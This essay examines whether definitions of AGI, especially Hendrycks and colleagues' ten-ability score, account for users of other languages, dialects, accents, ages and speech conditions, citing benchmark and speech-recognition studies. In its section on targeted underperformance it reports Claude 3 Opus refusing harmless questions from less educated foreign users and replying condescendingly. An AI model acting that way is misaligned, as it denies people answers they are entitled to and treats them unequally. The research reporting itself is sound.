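The critics are right about the word "general". A standard that nearly everyone would fail can still be useful, for example to decide when a system could replace a whole research team, but "human-level" is a misleading name for it. By their argument, a definition also can't require a system to understand every user's language, since no human understands every language.

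The choice is more complicated for machines because their abilities are so uneven. By the time a system matches the average person at everything, it will probably be far better than people at most things. The low standard and the high one may be closer together for machines than for humans, and when a system meets either would depend on the abilities it gains last.

### The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*

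Hendrycks and colleagues give the most detailed specification of a human comparator, so we can check what role users play in it. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and narrower ones within them, such as finding a path through a maze. Their definition uses ten broad abilities worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% qualifies as an AGI.

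| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

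Both models had uneven scores. GPT-5, for example, earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. These results do not describe current systems such as GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the two older models.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect mostly ordinary research and engineering to close the remaining gap. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

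### Where users enter the score

Three items, worth eight points out of 100, bear most directly on whose language and requests a system can handle.

The English usage item, worth three points, requires the system to recognize ungrammatical sentences and find typos in a paragraph and in a longer document. It comes from a narrow ability in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, also called "English Usage". No other language has its own item. A well-educated adult in São Paulo who knows no English would lose all three points, even if someone translated the rest of the test into Portuguese.

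In speech recognition, a system earns two points for transcribing clear recordings as accurately as a human and two more for noisy ones. Its word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words, must be below 5.83% on the easier half of the test and below 12.69% on the harder half.

Both sets of recordings come from LibriSpeech, a collection of public-domain audiobooks. The instructions mention traffic and pub noise, but someone reading aloud speaks very differently from someone explaining a problem with a landlord. The instructions also don't require a system to transcribe "very strong accents" for full marks, so testers could treat the woman's speech as outside the scope of the item, on which GPT-5 earned all four points.

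The item on adhering to a user's preferences, worth 1 point, requires the system to remember what a particular user has told it, such as how to sign off emails, and apply this a week later without a reminder. GPT-5 scored zero. This item comes closest to testing whether a system adapts to its user, but the user has to state the preference or correct the system. Someone who does not realize that the system has misunderstood cannot do either.

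Two further points go to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want. In the example story, a shopper named Mary picks up a can of moldy chips, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mold. A system could answer such questions well and still misjudge what its own user knows, because the story includes the relevant facts and a real user often leaves them out.

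These weights matter for forecasts such as Khoja's. A system that recognized no speech and never remembered a preference would lose five points, so it could still score 95%.

### Full marks in one language

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and "not culturally agnostic". They label their questions about culture "US-centric". One is to name the president of the United States, and another is to give the next word after hearing the opening of "White Christmas". They test many of the knowledge items with Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit.

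A system that knew only standard English could earn every point. It could read, write and converse in English, and learn about Iranian government or the Ottoman Empire from English books. The preferences it had to remember could come from one English-speaking user. It could be unable to understand any sentence in most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, or in English spoken with a very strong accent, and still be an AGI by this definition.

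Defenders can reply that the definition consists of tasks, not the particular examples. Hendrycks and colleagues say solving the examples does not prove a system has solved the task, and they invite testers to use the best evaluations available at the time. They also suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" that testers can keep adding tasks to. A tester could therefore set the reading questions in Swahili and refuse full marks to a system that failed them.

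This reply works for items with a general description, such as reading comprehension or common sense. It works less well where the text is explicit. The English usage item is limited to English, and the speech item excludes very strong accents. For writing, Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of four out of six on essay questions from the GRE, an English-language exam for graduate school, earns all three points, provided the system has not memorized answers and its performance is robust.

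Testers who add languages also have to decide how many to require. The comparator offers little help, since most well-educated adults speak only a few. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different scores for the same system. One tester could give a system 100% after testing it in English, while another who tested it in ten languages could give it less, and both could say they had followed the definition.

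### Why one test can measure different things

A translated test may not measure the same ability in everyone who takes it. To do so, it needs what psychologists call "measurement invariance", meaning that people with the same underlying ability get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to.

A simple model of a test score is:

score = τ + λ × θ + error

Here θ is the person's ability, λ is how much the score rises per unit of ability, and τ is the score when θ = 0. Suppose two pupils are equally good at arithmetic, with θ = 5, and take a test of word problems in English, for which λ = 10. The first pupil reads English fluently, and τ is 30 for fluent readers, so that pupil can expect 30 + 10 × 5 = 80. The second is still learning English and misreads some questions. If this lowers τ to 10 for learners, the second pupil can expect only 60. The 20-point gap comes from reading,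 although the test is supposed to measure arithmetic.

Comparing group averages is fair only if λ and τ are both the same in the two groups. If λ is lower for learners, the test is also worse at distinguishing good arithmeticians from bad ones among them. But a gap in average scores does not by itself show that a test lacks invariance, since one group may have had less teaching in the subject. Psychologists have to check whether people of equal ability from different groups get different scores, usually by analysing patterns in the answers to many questions.

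Psychologists designed these tests for people, and machines differ from those people much more than any two groups of people differ from each other. GPT-4 scored zero on the letter items in *A Definition of AGI*, which include counting the r's in "raspberry". A person who could not do this would probably be unable to read, but GPT-4 earned two of the three points for reading comprehension and all three for writing. Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, often whole words or parts of words, so a spelling question tests something different in them than it does in people.

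Morris and colleagues warn that psychological tests may not be valid for computers and that evaluators must check this first. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that reasoning puzzles predict how well people do on other mental tests but may not do so for AI, which is one reason they weight all ten abilities equally. Equal weighting avoids treating one ability as a stand-in for the rest, but it does not show that each test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person.

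The usual checks for invariance compare different test-takers who answer the same questions, so they would miss problems that arise when one AI system answers questions from different people. A high score on questions in clear, standard English shows how well the system does when someone asks in that way. To learn whether the result holds for other users, evaluators would have to vary the wording and the speakers.

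### The dispute over the general factor

The list of ten abilities comes from factor analysis, the method that also produced the general factor, g. Researchers give many people many tests, calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests are correlated, and look for a small number of hidden factors that could explain the correlations.

Critics accept the correlations but dispute what causes them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible but cannot rule out other causes that would produce the same pattern. For example, reading well helps a child learn history and mathematics, and studying those subjects gives the child more practice in reading. The skills could become correlated even without a single underlying capacity.

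Another criticism is that the concept is circular, because researchers cannot validate a measure of intelligence without appealing to intelligence tests. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. He also worried that the concept behind the tests kept only what they could measure and left out much of what people mean by intelligence. One answer is to use g as shorthand for the correlations and make no claim about causes. This answers both criticisms but makes g less useful for saying what a machine would need to be intelligent.

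The dispute has lasted so long partly because people have used test scores to rank human groups. Critics say that the tests are racist and ableist, and that a standardized test cannot capture how varied people's lives and abilities are. They cite the influence of teachers' expectations and stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. Some large later studies have failed to reproduce that effect, so it is weaker evidence than it once seemed. Disability advocates argue that testing people alone and under standard conditions ignores what they can do with the support they have in everyday life.

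Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the most disputed step, since their score does not depend on the existence of g. They do compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, an analogy they take from Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g. But a reader could reject the analogy and still use the ten separate scores.

Their reliance on factor analysis also means that their list of abilities can leave out things almost anyone can do, and this matters more for user groups. The method works from differences between people, so an ability that everyone in the sample has to the same degree produces no correlations and no factor. For example, when two people with different dialects misunderstand each other, they usually notice, and they ask again or rephrase until they understand. Hendrycks and colleagues award a point for natural conversation, but they test whether the system avoids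 long delays and excessive interruptions.

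## Languages, accents and speech the system does not understand

An intake failure happens before a system starts reasoning about a request. The woman asking about her deposit might type in a language that barely appears in the model's training data, or speak with an accent that leads the speech recognizer to transcribe the wrong words. Leading models have become much better at less common languages, though they still do best in the major ones. In speech recognition, the accuracy gap between standard and other accents has not reliably shrunk.

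### How intake failures arise

Language models learn mostly from web text, and some languages have far more of it than others. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) estimates that English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used here as a proxy for typical training data, while Fijian makes up about 0.0001%. The number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but the Philippine internet is largely in English, so training data probably contains less Tagalog than that number suggests.

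A dialect of a well-supported language can be just as scarce in training data. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, cite research showing that African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar and pronunciation, accounts for only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open training collections. The filters developers commonly use to remove low-quality text also remove African American English more often than mainstream American English.

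A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens for a model. Developers usually build it from the letter sequences that occur most often in a sample of text, so a common English word becomes one token while a word in a rarer language may become several. *The African Language Tax* compares eleven tokenizers. The table shows how many tokens each language takes for every token of English, with the tokenizer that uses the fewest tokens and the one that uses the most.

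| Language | Fewest tokens | Most tokens |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| Swahili | 1.29 | 2.02 |
| Yoruba | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 2.90 |
| Amharic | 2.47 | 9.68 |

Extra tokens make a request slower and more expensive, and leave less room for the rest of the conversation. Developers can reduce the number by changing the tokenizer. *The African Language Tax* (2026) gives 9.67 for Amharic with Meta's Llama 3.1 tokenizer but 3.05 with Llama 4's. But a high count doesn't prove that a model misunderstands the language. Zulu needs more than twice as many tokens as English with every tokenizer in the comparison, yet the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of Zulu texts about as well as it did for English ones.

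A traditional speech recognizer has an acoustic model, which estimates what sounds are in a recording, and a language model, which estimates what words are likely to occur together. Many newer systems do both jobs in one neural network. A dialect can cause errors in either job. Speakers of African American English often pronounce "test" as "tes'", so a sound the acoustic model was trained to detect may be missing. They may also say "She happy", to which a language model trained on the standard variety assigns a low probability.

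Tests can miss these failures because they assume a standard form of the language. M-GATE, for example, includes a language only if it has settled spelling and a widely accepted standard. This rule excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. The rule makes it easier to agree on correct answers, but Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that it favors languages with institutional support.

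Speech tests are similarly selective. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) counted 61 evaluations in developers' reports on ten families of speech recognizers. Only 12 took a variety of accents into account at all, while all 61 included mainstream US English. A developer who relies on such tests could unknowingly release a system that works worse for many speakers.

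### Leading models across languages

Burkert and colleagues at the language-services company RWS tested 53 models in 30 languages. In their translation test, a model translates an English sentence into another language, such as Fijian, and then translates the result back into English in a separate request. Three smaller AI models grade from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. If "It's raining cats and dogs" comes back as "It's raining heavily", it can still get a 5. To check the grades, the researchers had three professional linguists score 300 of the same pairs of original and back-translated sentences. The linguists' average grades had a correlation of 0.78 with the models' average grades.

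The final scores run from 0 to 1. Every language gets the same English sentences, so the scores are comparable across languages. On the 50 hardest sentences, the average over all models was 0.89 for Portuguese, 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French. The lowest scores were 0.29 for Fijian, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.31 for Guarani. On the original scale, Portuguese gets about 4.6 and Fijian about 2.2. A score of 2 means a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong.

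Scores correlate strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. Maltese is an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares. Burkert and colleagues suggest that its status as an official European Union language helps, because such languages have plenty of carefully translated text. A language may therefore score well without a huge web presence.

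The gap is narrowing with newer models. Over the period the tested models cover, the average score for the ten least-supported languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the nine best-supported languages other than English rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap therefore fell from 0.49 to 0.34. The best-supported languages had little room to improve, but the gain for the least-supported ones is large in itself, and the best recent models score about 0.74 on them.

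A second benchmark translates each sentence through a chain of four languages and then back into English. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on chains of high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text) and 79.4 on chains of low-resource ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 on the low-resource chains. For speakers of low-resource languages, the choice of model can therefore matter about as much as the difference between their language and a major one.

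Round-trip translation tests reading only indirectly, though. The model reads only Fijian that it wrote itself, so a bad result may mean that it writes the language poorly, not that it can't read it. M-GATE also tests reading alone by asking models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The best model did only modestly better than chance, but linguists had picked those sentences to fool AI models. The same models did well on ordinary errors.

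*Left Behind* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a user would experience. Across 2,000 responses, models scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower when prompted in Kazakh or Mongolian than in English. The only model designed specifically for many languages did worst, and produced text in a related but wrong language. These scores still don't show whether a model misunderstood a question or understood it and answered badly.

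The size of the gap also depends on the task. Gemini 2.0 matched its English results on topic classification in Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Amharic and Zulu, but in the same evaluation, translation into African languages was much harder. A system may need only a few familiar words to tell that a message is about housing, but to advise the woman about her deposit, it has to work out who owes what to whom.

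Developers often report a single average, which can hide a failure in one language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average accuracy of 94.0% across 42 languages on a translated test of general knowledge. A model that scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the other would have the same average. The real spread may be much smaller, but older results show that it can be wide. Of the five models on Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page, the one that did best in Yoruba scored 78.9% in that language and 96.7% in Hindi.

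### Word error rate

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate (WER). They compare the system's transcript with a correct one and count the words it replaced (S), left out (D, for deletions) and added (I, for insertions). They then divide the total by the number of words in the correct transcript, N:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose the woman says "My landlord never returned my deposit" and the system writes "My landlord has returned my deposit". It has replaced one word out of six, so the WER is about 17%. If it had written "My landlord never returned the deposit", the WER would be the same, but only the first mistake reverses her meaning. WER can also exceed 100%, because a system can add any number of words that nobody said.

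A WER of 10% therefore doesn't mean that a system misunderstands one request in ten. It could make harmless slips in many requests or get a few completely wrong. But the system will usually misunderstand more requests from a group with a much higher WER.

### Dialects and accents

Much of the current research on dialects starts from *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, which Allison Koenecke and colleagues published in 2020. They tested five commercial systems and found a word error rate roughly twice as high for speakers of African American English as for white speakers. Mojarad and Tang note that the gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases. Unusual wording couldn't explain that result, so Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the acoustic models.

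Mojarad and Tang tested which features of African American English cause errors by running five speech recognition models on 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers. Dropping "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Dropping a final consonant, as in "tes'", mostly affected only that word. When both occurred in one utterance, their effects added together but did not amplify each other.

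Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. A developer could therefore report a lower WER for speakers of the dialect even if the dialect's features still raise the error rate as much as before. This result covers two features and a few model families, so it doesn't show that scale can never help.

Speech recognizers have similar problems with other dialects. Mojarad and Tang review a study of Newcastle English that traced most errors to local pronunciation, and another that found OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used recognizer, was more accurate on North American accents than on British and Australian ones. More balanced data may not be enough to fix this. An Irish-language system trained on equal amounts of each dialect still performed better on some dialects than on others.

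The broadest evidence on change over time comes from Metzger and colleagues, who ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. Most of the recordings came from people who speak English as a second language. For each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between standard southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream US English and the English of Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

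The gap shrank significantly in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap grew back to its historical average with the latest releases. Some new systems also did far worse than older ones. Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper on one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

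These figures somewhat overstate the problem for a typical speaker, because they use the worst accent in each set. They also mix products with different aims. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, so its poor result doesn't mean speech recognition as a whole got worse. And with only 16 systems, a moderate decline in the gap might not be statistically significant. Still, the study gives little reason to expect the gap to close by itself. Users can't control which recognizer an app runs, so an update could make the app stop recognizing their speech.

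### Children, stuttering and illness

Children have shorter vocal tracts and less stable pronunciation than adults, and developers train most recognizers mainly on adults. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) collects results for Whisper-based systems on several sets of recordings:

| Recordings | WER for adults | WER for children |
|---|---|---|
| A private collection | 14.7% | 15.0% |
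| A collection with children aged 3 to 5 | 12% | 18% |
| American homes, from head-mounted cameras | 30–37% | 21–111% |

The gap almost disappears in the first collection, so high error rates for children are not inevitable. In the home recordings, the youngest children had the highest error rates. Background noise and distance from the microphone make these recordings difficult for everyone, as the adults' results show.

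For Arabic-speaking children, *Arabic Little STT* (2025) found a word error rate of 119% with the medium-sized version of Whisper, compared with 60.3% and 20.4% on two collections of mostly adult speech. The recordings may differ in other ways too, so age may not explain the whole gap. A larger and newer version, Large v3, reduced the children's rate to 66%, but a faster variant of it, which a developer might choose for its speed, had a rate of 125%.

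Speech recognition systems understand some children less well than others of the same age. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) used recordings of autism assessments. Error rates were higher for children with more severe symptoms, and age made little difference among children with similar symptoms. An average error rate for all children can therefore hide the higher rate for those with more severe symptoms.

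Fairly small changes can help a lot. In *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026), the best single model for Dutch children was a version of Whisper tuned on only about eight hours of Dutch child speech. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) changed the part of the system that converts sound into input for the neural network, and the WER fell to 11.08%, compared with 17.42% for an earlier system adapted to children. These results suggest that the missing ability is often easy to add. But engineers added it by retraining the systems, which is different from a system learning to understand a child during a conversation.

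People who stutter may repeat a sound, stretch it or get stuck in the middle of a word. A recognizer can turn the repetitions into extra words, and a voice assistant may take a silent block for the end of the request and start answering. Word error rate is a poor measure of both problems. If someone says "my my my landlord" and the correct transcript includes every repetition, a system that writes "my landlord" has a word error rate of 50%, even though it has preserved the meaning. Tests that use complete recordings also can't show whether the system would have interrupted the speaker.

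Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and strokes can weaken the muscles used in speech or make them harder to control, which leaves some people with quiet or slurred speech. The effects differ greatly between people, so a speech recognizer that works for one may fail for another. Developers can tune a recognizer to a single speaker, but that person has to record samples first and may need to record new ones as the illness progresses.

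### Sign languages

American Sign Language is a separate language from English, with its own grammar, and is very different from British Sign Language. Signers use their faces, their bodies and the space in front of them as well as their hands. No sign language has a written form in wide everyday use, so developers cannot collect text in one from the web as they do for Portuguese. They need video of many signers and reliable translations.

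A system that accepts only text and sound cannot receive a signed question. A deaf signer can type in English instead, but English may be their second language, and the system still doesn't handle the language they use most. A system that accepts video must recognize more than single signs, because signs blend into one another in conversation and a facial expression can turn a statement into a question. Text-based benchmarks such as M-GATE don't test any of this, so a high multilingual score is not evidence that a system understands sign languages.

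### How well people understand an unfamiliar dialect

People also misunderstand dialects, even when their job is to transcribe speech. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested Philadelphia court reporters on African American English. The 27 participants made up about a third of the city's official court reporters, and all had to be certified as at least 95% accurate. In a blog post also titled *Testifying While Black*, Jones and Kalbfeld explain that this certification is based mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges.

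The researchers recorded nine native speakers of the dialect, each reading 83 sentences taken from real speech. The court reporters heard each sentence twice, with clearer sound than they were used to in court, and had ten seconds to write it down. They got 82.9% of the words right, but only 59.5% of the sentences were entirely correct. In 31% of the sentences, their errors changed who did what, when or where. One reporter turned "He a delivery man" into "he's Larry, man".

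The court reporters did even worse when the researchers asked them to restate the sentences in standard English, which is not part of their job. Only about a third of the paraphrases were accurate, which matches the account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Some reporters wrote down every word correctly and still misunderstood the sentence. A language model could likewise misunderstand a request even when it is given a perfect transcript.

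Black court reporters did not transcribe significantly more accurately than white ones. The researchers also tested seven lawyers, three of whom spoke African American English, and TribLive reports that the Black lawyers did much better than the others. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result fits the common-sense view that familiarity with a dialect matters more than professional transcription training.

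The court reporters' results are not directly comparable with a machine's WER, because the researchers chose sentences full of features of the dialect and played them without context, which made the test harder than ordinary conversation. The study does show that the meaning of "human-level" understanding of a dialect can depend greatly on which people set the standard. A system that did as well as these court reporters would still get two sentences in five wrong, and it would fall far short of someone who grew up with the dialect, such as the woman's sister.

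People can also ask a speaker to repeat or explain. Philadelphia's court rules tell reporters to do this when they are unsure, but many reporters told the researchers that they felt discouraged from doing so. A voice assistant could ask too, if it detects that it may have misheard.

### An emergency service in 55 languages

When a company lists a language as supported, it may mean only that the system accepts it. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes an Ohio city of 900,000 people that added automatic translation to its service for texting 911, the US emergency number. The city had accepted texts in English since 2019, mainly for deaf and hard-of-hearing people and those who could not safely speak. After adding the translation tool, it told residents they could text in their native language, but the 55 languages the tool supported did not include some of the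 most common ones in the county.

Court and Downing visited the emergency center in September 2025 with two colleagues who speak Arabic and Nepali. The tool handled only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, which people rarely use in text messages. Its vocabulary and spelling differed from the colleague's everyday Arabic, which caused problems. For Nepali, the tool recognized only the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that almost always texts in Latin letters. The Nepali-speaking colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

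Both languages were on the list, but the tool did not support them as people there write them. Court and colleagues warn that confusing support for a language with good support can have serious consequences. Their evidence is limited to one test session with phrases they chose to be challenging, and they did not measure error rates. They also could not determine exactly which model the tool used, so a leading model might have done better. But the emergency center had received no evaluation results from the software company, so its staff could not know how well the tool worked in any of the 55 languages.

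The city has human interpreters for voice calls and used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. A caller who reaches one can correct a misunderstanding. Someone who texts sees neither the translation nor the language the tool detected, and the dispatcher usually can't read the original message. If the tool mistranslates an address or an injury, both may miss the error.

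## The same question answered worse for some people

The woman asking about her deposit might type her question in standard English and mention that she left school at 14. If the system then refuses to answer or gives her worse advice than it gives her neighbor, that is a response failure. In 2024, researchers found severe failures of this kind in a leading model. Newer models react much less to what users say about themselves, but they still make more mistakes on questions written in a dialect.

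### The MIT experiments

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the first detailed study of the problem. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, using 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. They put a short biography of an imaginary user before each question and compared the results with those for the question alone.

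One biography describes a neuroscientist from Boston. Another describes Alexei, who lives in a Russian village, had little schooling and writes in broken English about fishing and old cars. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On SciQ, only Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users.

In another experiment, the biographies listed the same hobbies and differed only in education and country. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

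| Biography | Claude, SciQ | Claude, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | Llama 3, SciQ | Llama 3, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 78.2 | 96.2 | 81.0 | 88.7 | 44.1 |
| American, highly educated | 94.1 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 79.9 | 67.4 | 48.5 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8 | 77.4 | 96.0 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 48.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 79.1 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
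| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 80.2 | 66.0 | 50.1 |

Claude lost 26 points on SciQ when the user's biography described a less educated Iranian, but only 4 when it described a less educated American. GPT-4's score hardly changed with these biographies, though with another set it fell two to three points on SciQ for less educated users from every country tested. Every biography lowered Llama 3's SciQ score, but the highly educated American's lowered it more than the less educated American's, and on TruthfulQA Llama 3 did best for the less educated Iranian.

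Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.01% from less educated Americans and 3.61% when there was no biography. It answered a question about nuclear bombs correctly when there was no biography, but told Alexei it was not comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreign users slightly less often than when there was no biography.

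Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged Claude's language to be condescending, patronizing or mocking in 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* reports these as percentages of refusals, not of all answers. If the same share applied to less educated foreign users alone, they would have received such a reply to about one question in 21. The refusal category was somewhat loose, since in a few of the published examples Claude mocks the user's English but still gives the right answer.

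The experiments have important limits. The researchers used a language model to help invent most of the biographies, which they acknowledge are caricatures that may exaggerate the results. All the questions were in English. People rarely introduce themselves before asking a question, though the set-up may be more realistic for chatbots that remember facts about their users. The three models tested are now several generations old.

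### Stated identity in newer models

The closest follow-up is *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models on five sets of factual questions, with descriptions of users placed before the questions. Some descriptions fitted the question, such as a biology student asking about biology. Others came at random from a large collection, so a would-be shipbroker might ask about medicine. The descriptions were in standard English, which separates what users say about themselves from how they write.

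The table shows accuracy without a description and with a random one. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions and PubMedQA of questions from biomedical research.

| Model | TriviaQA, none | TriviaQA, random | PubMedQA, none | PubMedQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 87.6% | 60.0% | 40.2% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 92.8% | 92.3% | 53.2% | 44.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.1% | 88.3% | 49.4% | 45.1% |
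| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 45.1% | 41.8% |

Sonnet 3, from the same generation as the Claude model in the MIT study, did far worse when given a random description. The newer models' scores barely changed on general knowledge but still fell three to nine points on medical research.

Akpinar and colleagues also varied the user's apparent reading level. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, Sonnet 3.5 scored 53.8% for advanced readers and 48.5% for beginners. On TriviaQA, its accuracy was nearly the same for both groups. The user's attitude mattered more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Sonnet 3.5 scored 31.5% with no user description, 16.0% for users who distrusted most claims and 14.5% for users who believed everything they read.

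Outside experiments, a model usually has to infer who someone is from the conversation. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations. Llama 3 70B answered a little under half of the medical questions differently for Black and white users. But the researchers had picked the medical questions on which the model was least certain, and with thousands of conversations even a slight shift can be statistically significant. They also measured consistency rather than accuracy, so although the model was more likely to advise Black users to see a doctor, the study doesn't show whether that advice was better or worse.

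*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating each request with descriptions of 100 different imaginary Americans. The average similarity between the answers was 0.86, on a scale where 1 means identical content, and the models ranged from 0.67 to 0.91. The test does not check whether the facts are true, so a low score may only mean that a model gave people different facts that were equally good.

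The rise in refusals does not occur in every case. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. When the instruction was in African American English or Singaporean English instead, refusals fell almost to zero, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The completions were also slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, although more negative in tone. Only the instruction was in dialect, and the researchers wrote it with a language model's help, so the result may not apply to people who write whole questions in their own dialect.

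### Questions written in dialect

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) had 13 speakers of African American English rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning, keeping the numbers and conditions the same. Other people checked that the answers had not changed. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave a revised version of the test to newer models.

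| Model | Standard English | African American English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 |
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 63.3% | 59.6% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |

The first three rows come from Lin and colleagues and the last two from Yang, who corrected some problems and made the planning ones harder, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. Most of GPT-4o's gap came from the planning problems, on which its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2% in the dialect. Telling it to reason step by step removed much of that loss, but there is no sign that the gap shrank further between o1 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's three-point gap means that it gets about a third more problems wrong in the dialect.

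Yang compared the dialect with random typing errors on nine smaller models. Deleting, adding or replacing characters, or translating the problems into another language, lowered scores by at most 1.2 points on average, while the dialect lowered them by 3.1. The models therefore seem to struggle with the dialect specifically, beyond a general problem with unusual text.

Yang thinks the models understood the text and still answered it worse. The evidence is that a program that measures similarity of meaning scored matching texts in the two varieties at 0.92 or more, and unrelated texts at about 0.41. However, the models that solved the problems were separate from this program, and a high score does not guarantee that every detail survived. The program also gave a score of 0.96 to tweets with 5% of their characters replaced at random. A logic problem can depend on one word, so some of these errors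 may have occurred because the models failed to understand the text.

### Informal wording and imperfect English

Tone can affect medical advice even when the symptoms stay the same. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models and ten physicians whether patients could look after themselves, should see a doctor, or needed a test or referral. They then made some patient descriptions more emotional and colloquial, or more hesitant, and changed or removed the patient's gender in others.

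GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority advice 91.7% of the time on the original descriptions, slightly more often than individual physicians did. Its agreement fell by 10.1 points when the descriptions used colorful language. But a dramatic description can suggest a more serious illness, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. On those cases, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across all the changes to the descriptions, while two other models lost 13 points or more. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but this comparison favors them because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians' advice was stable.

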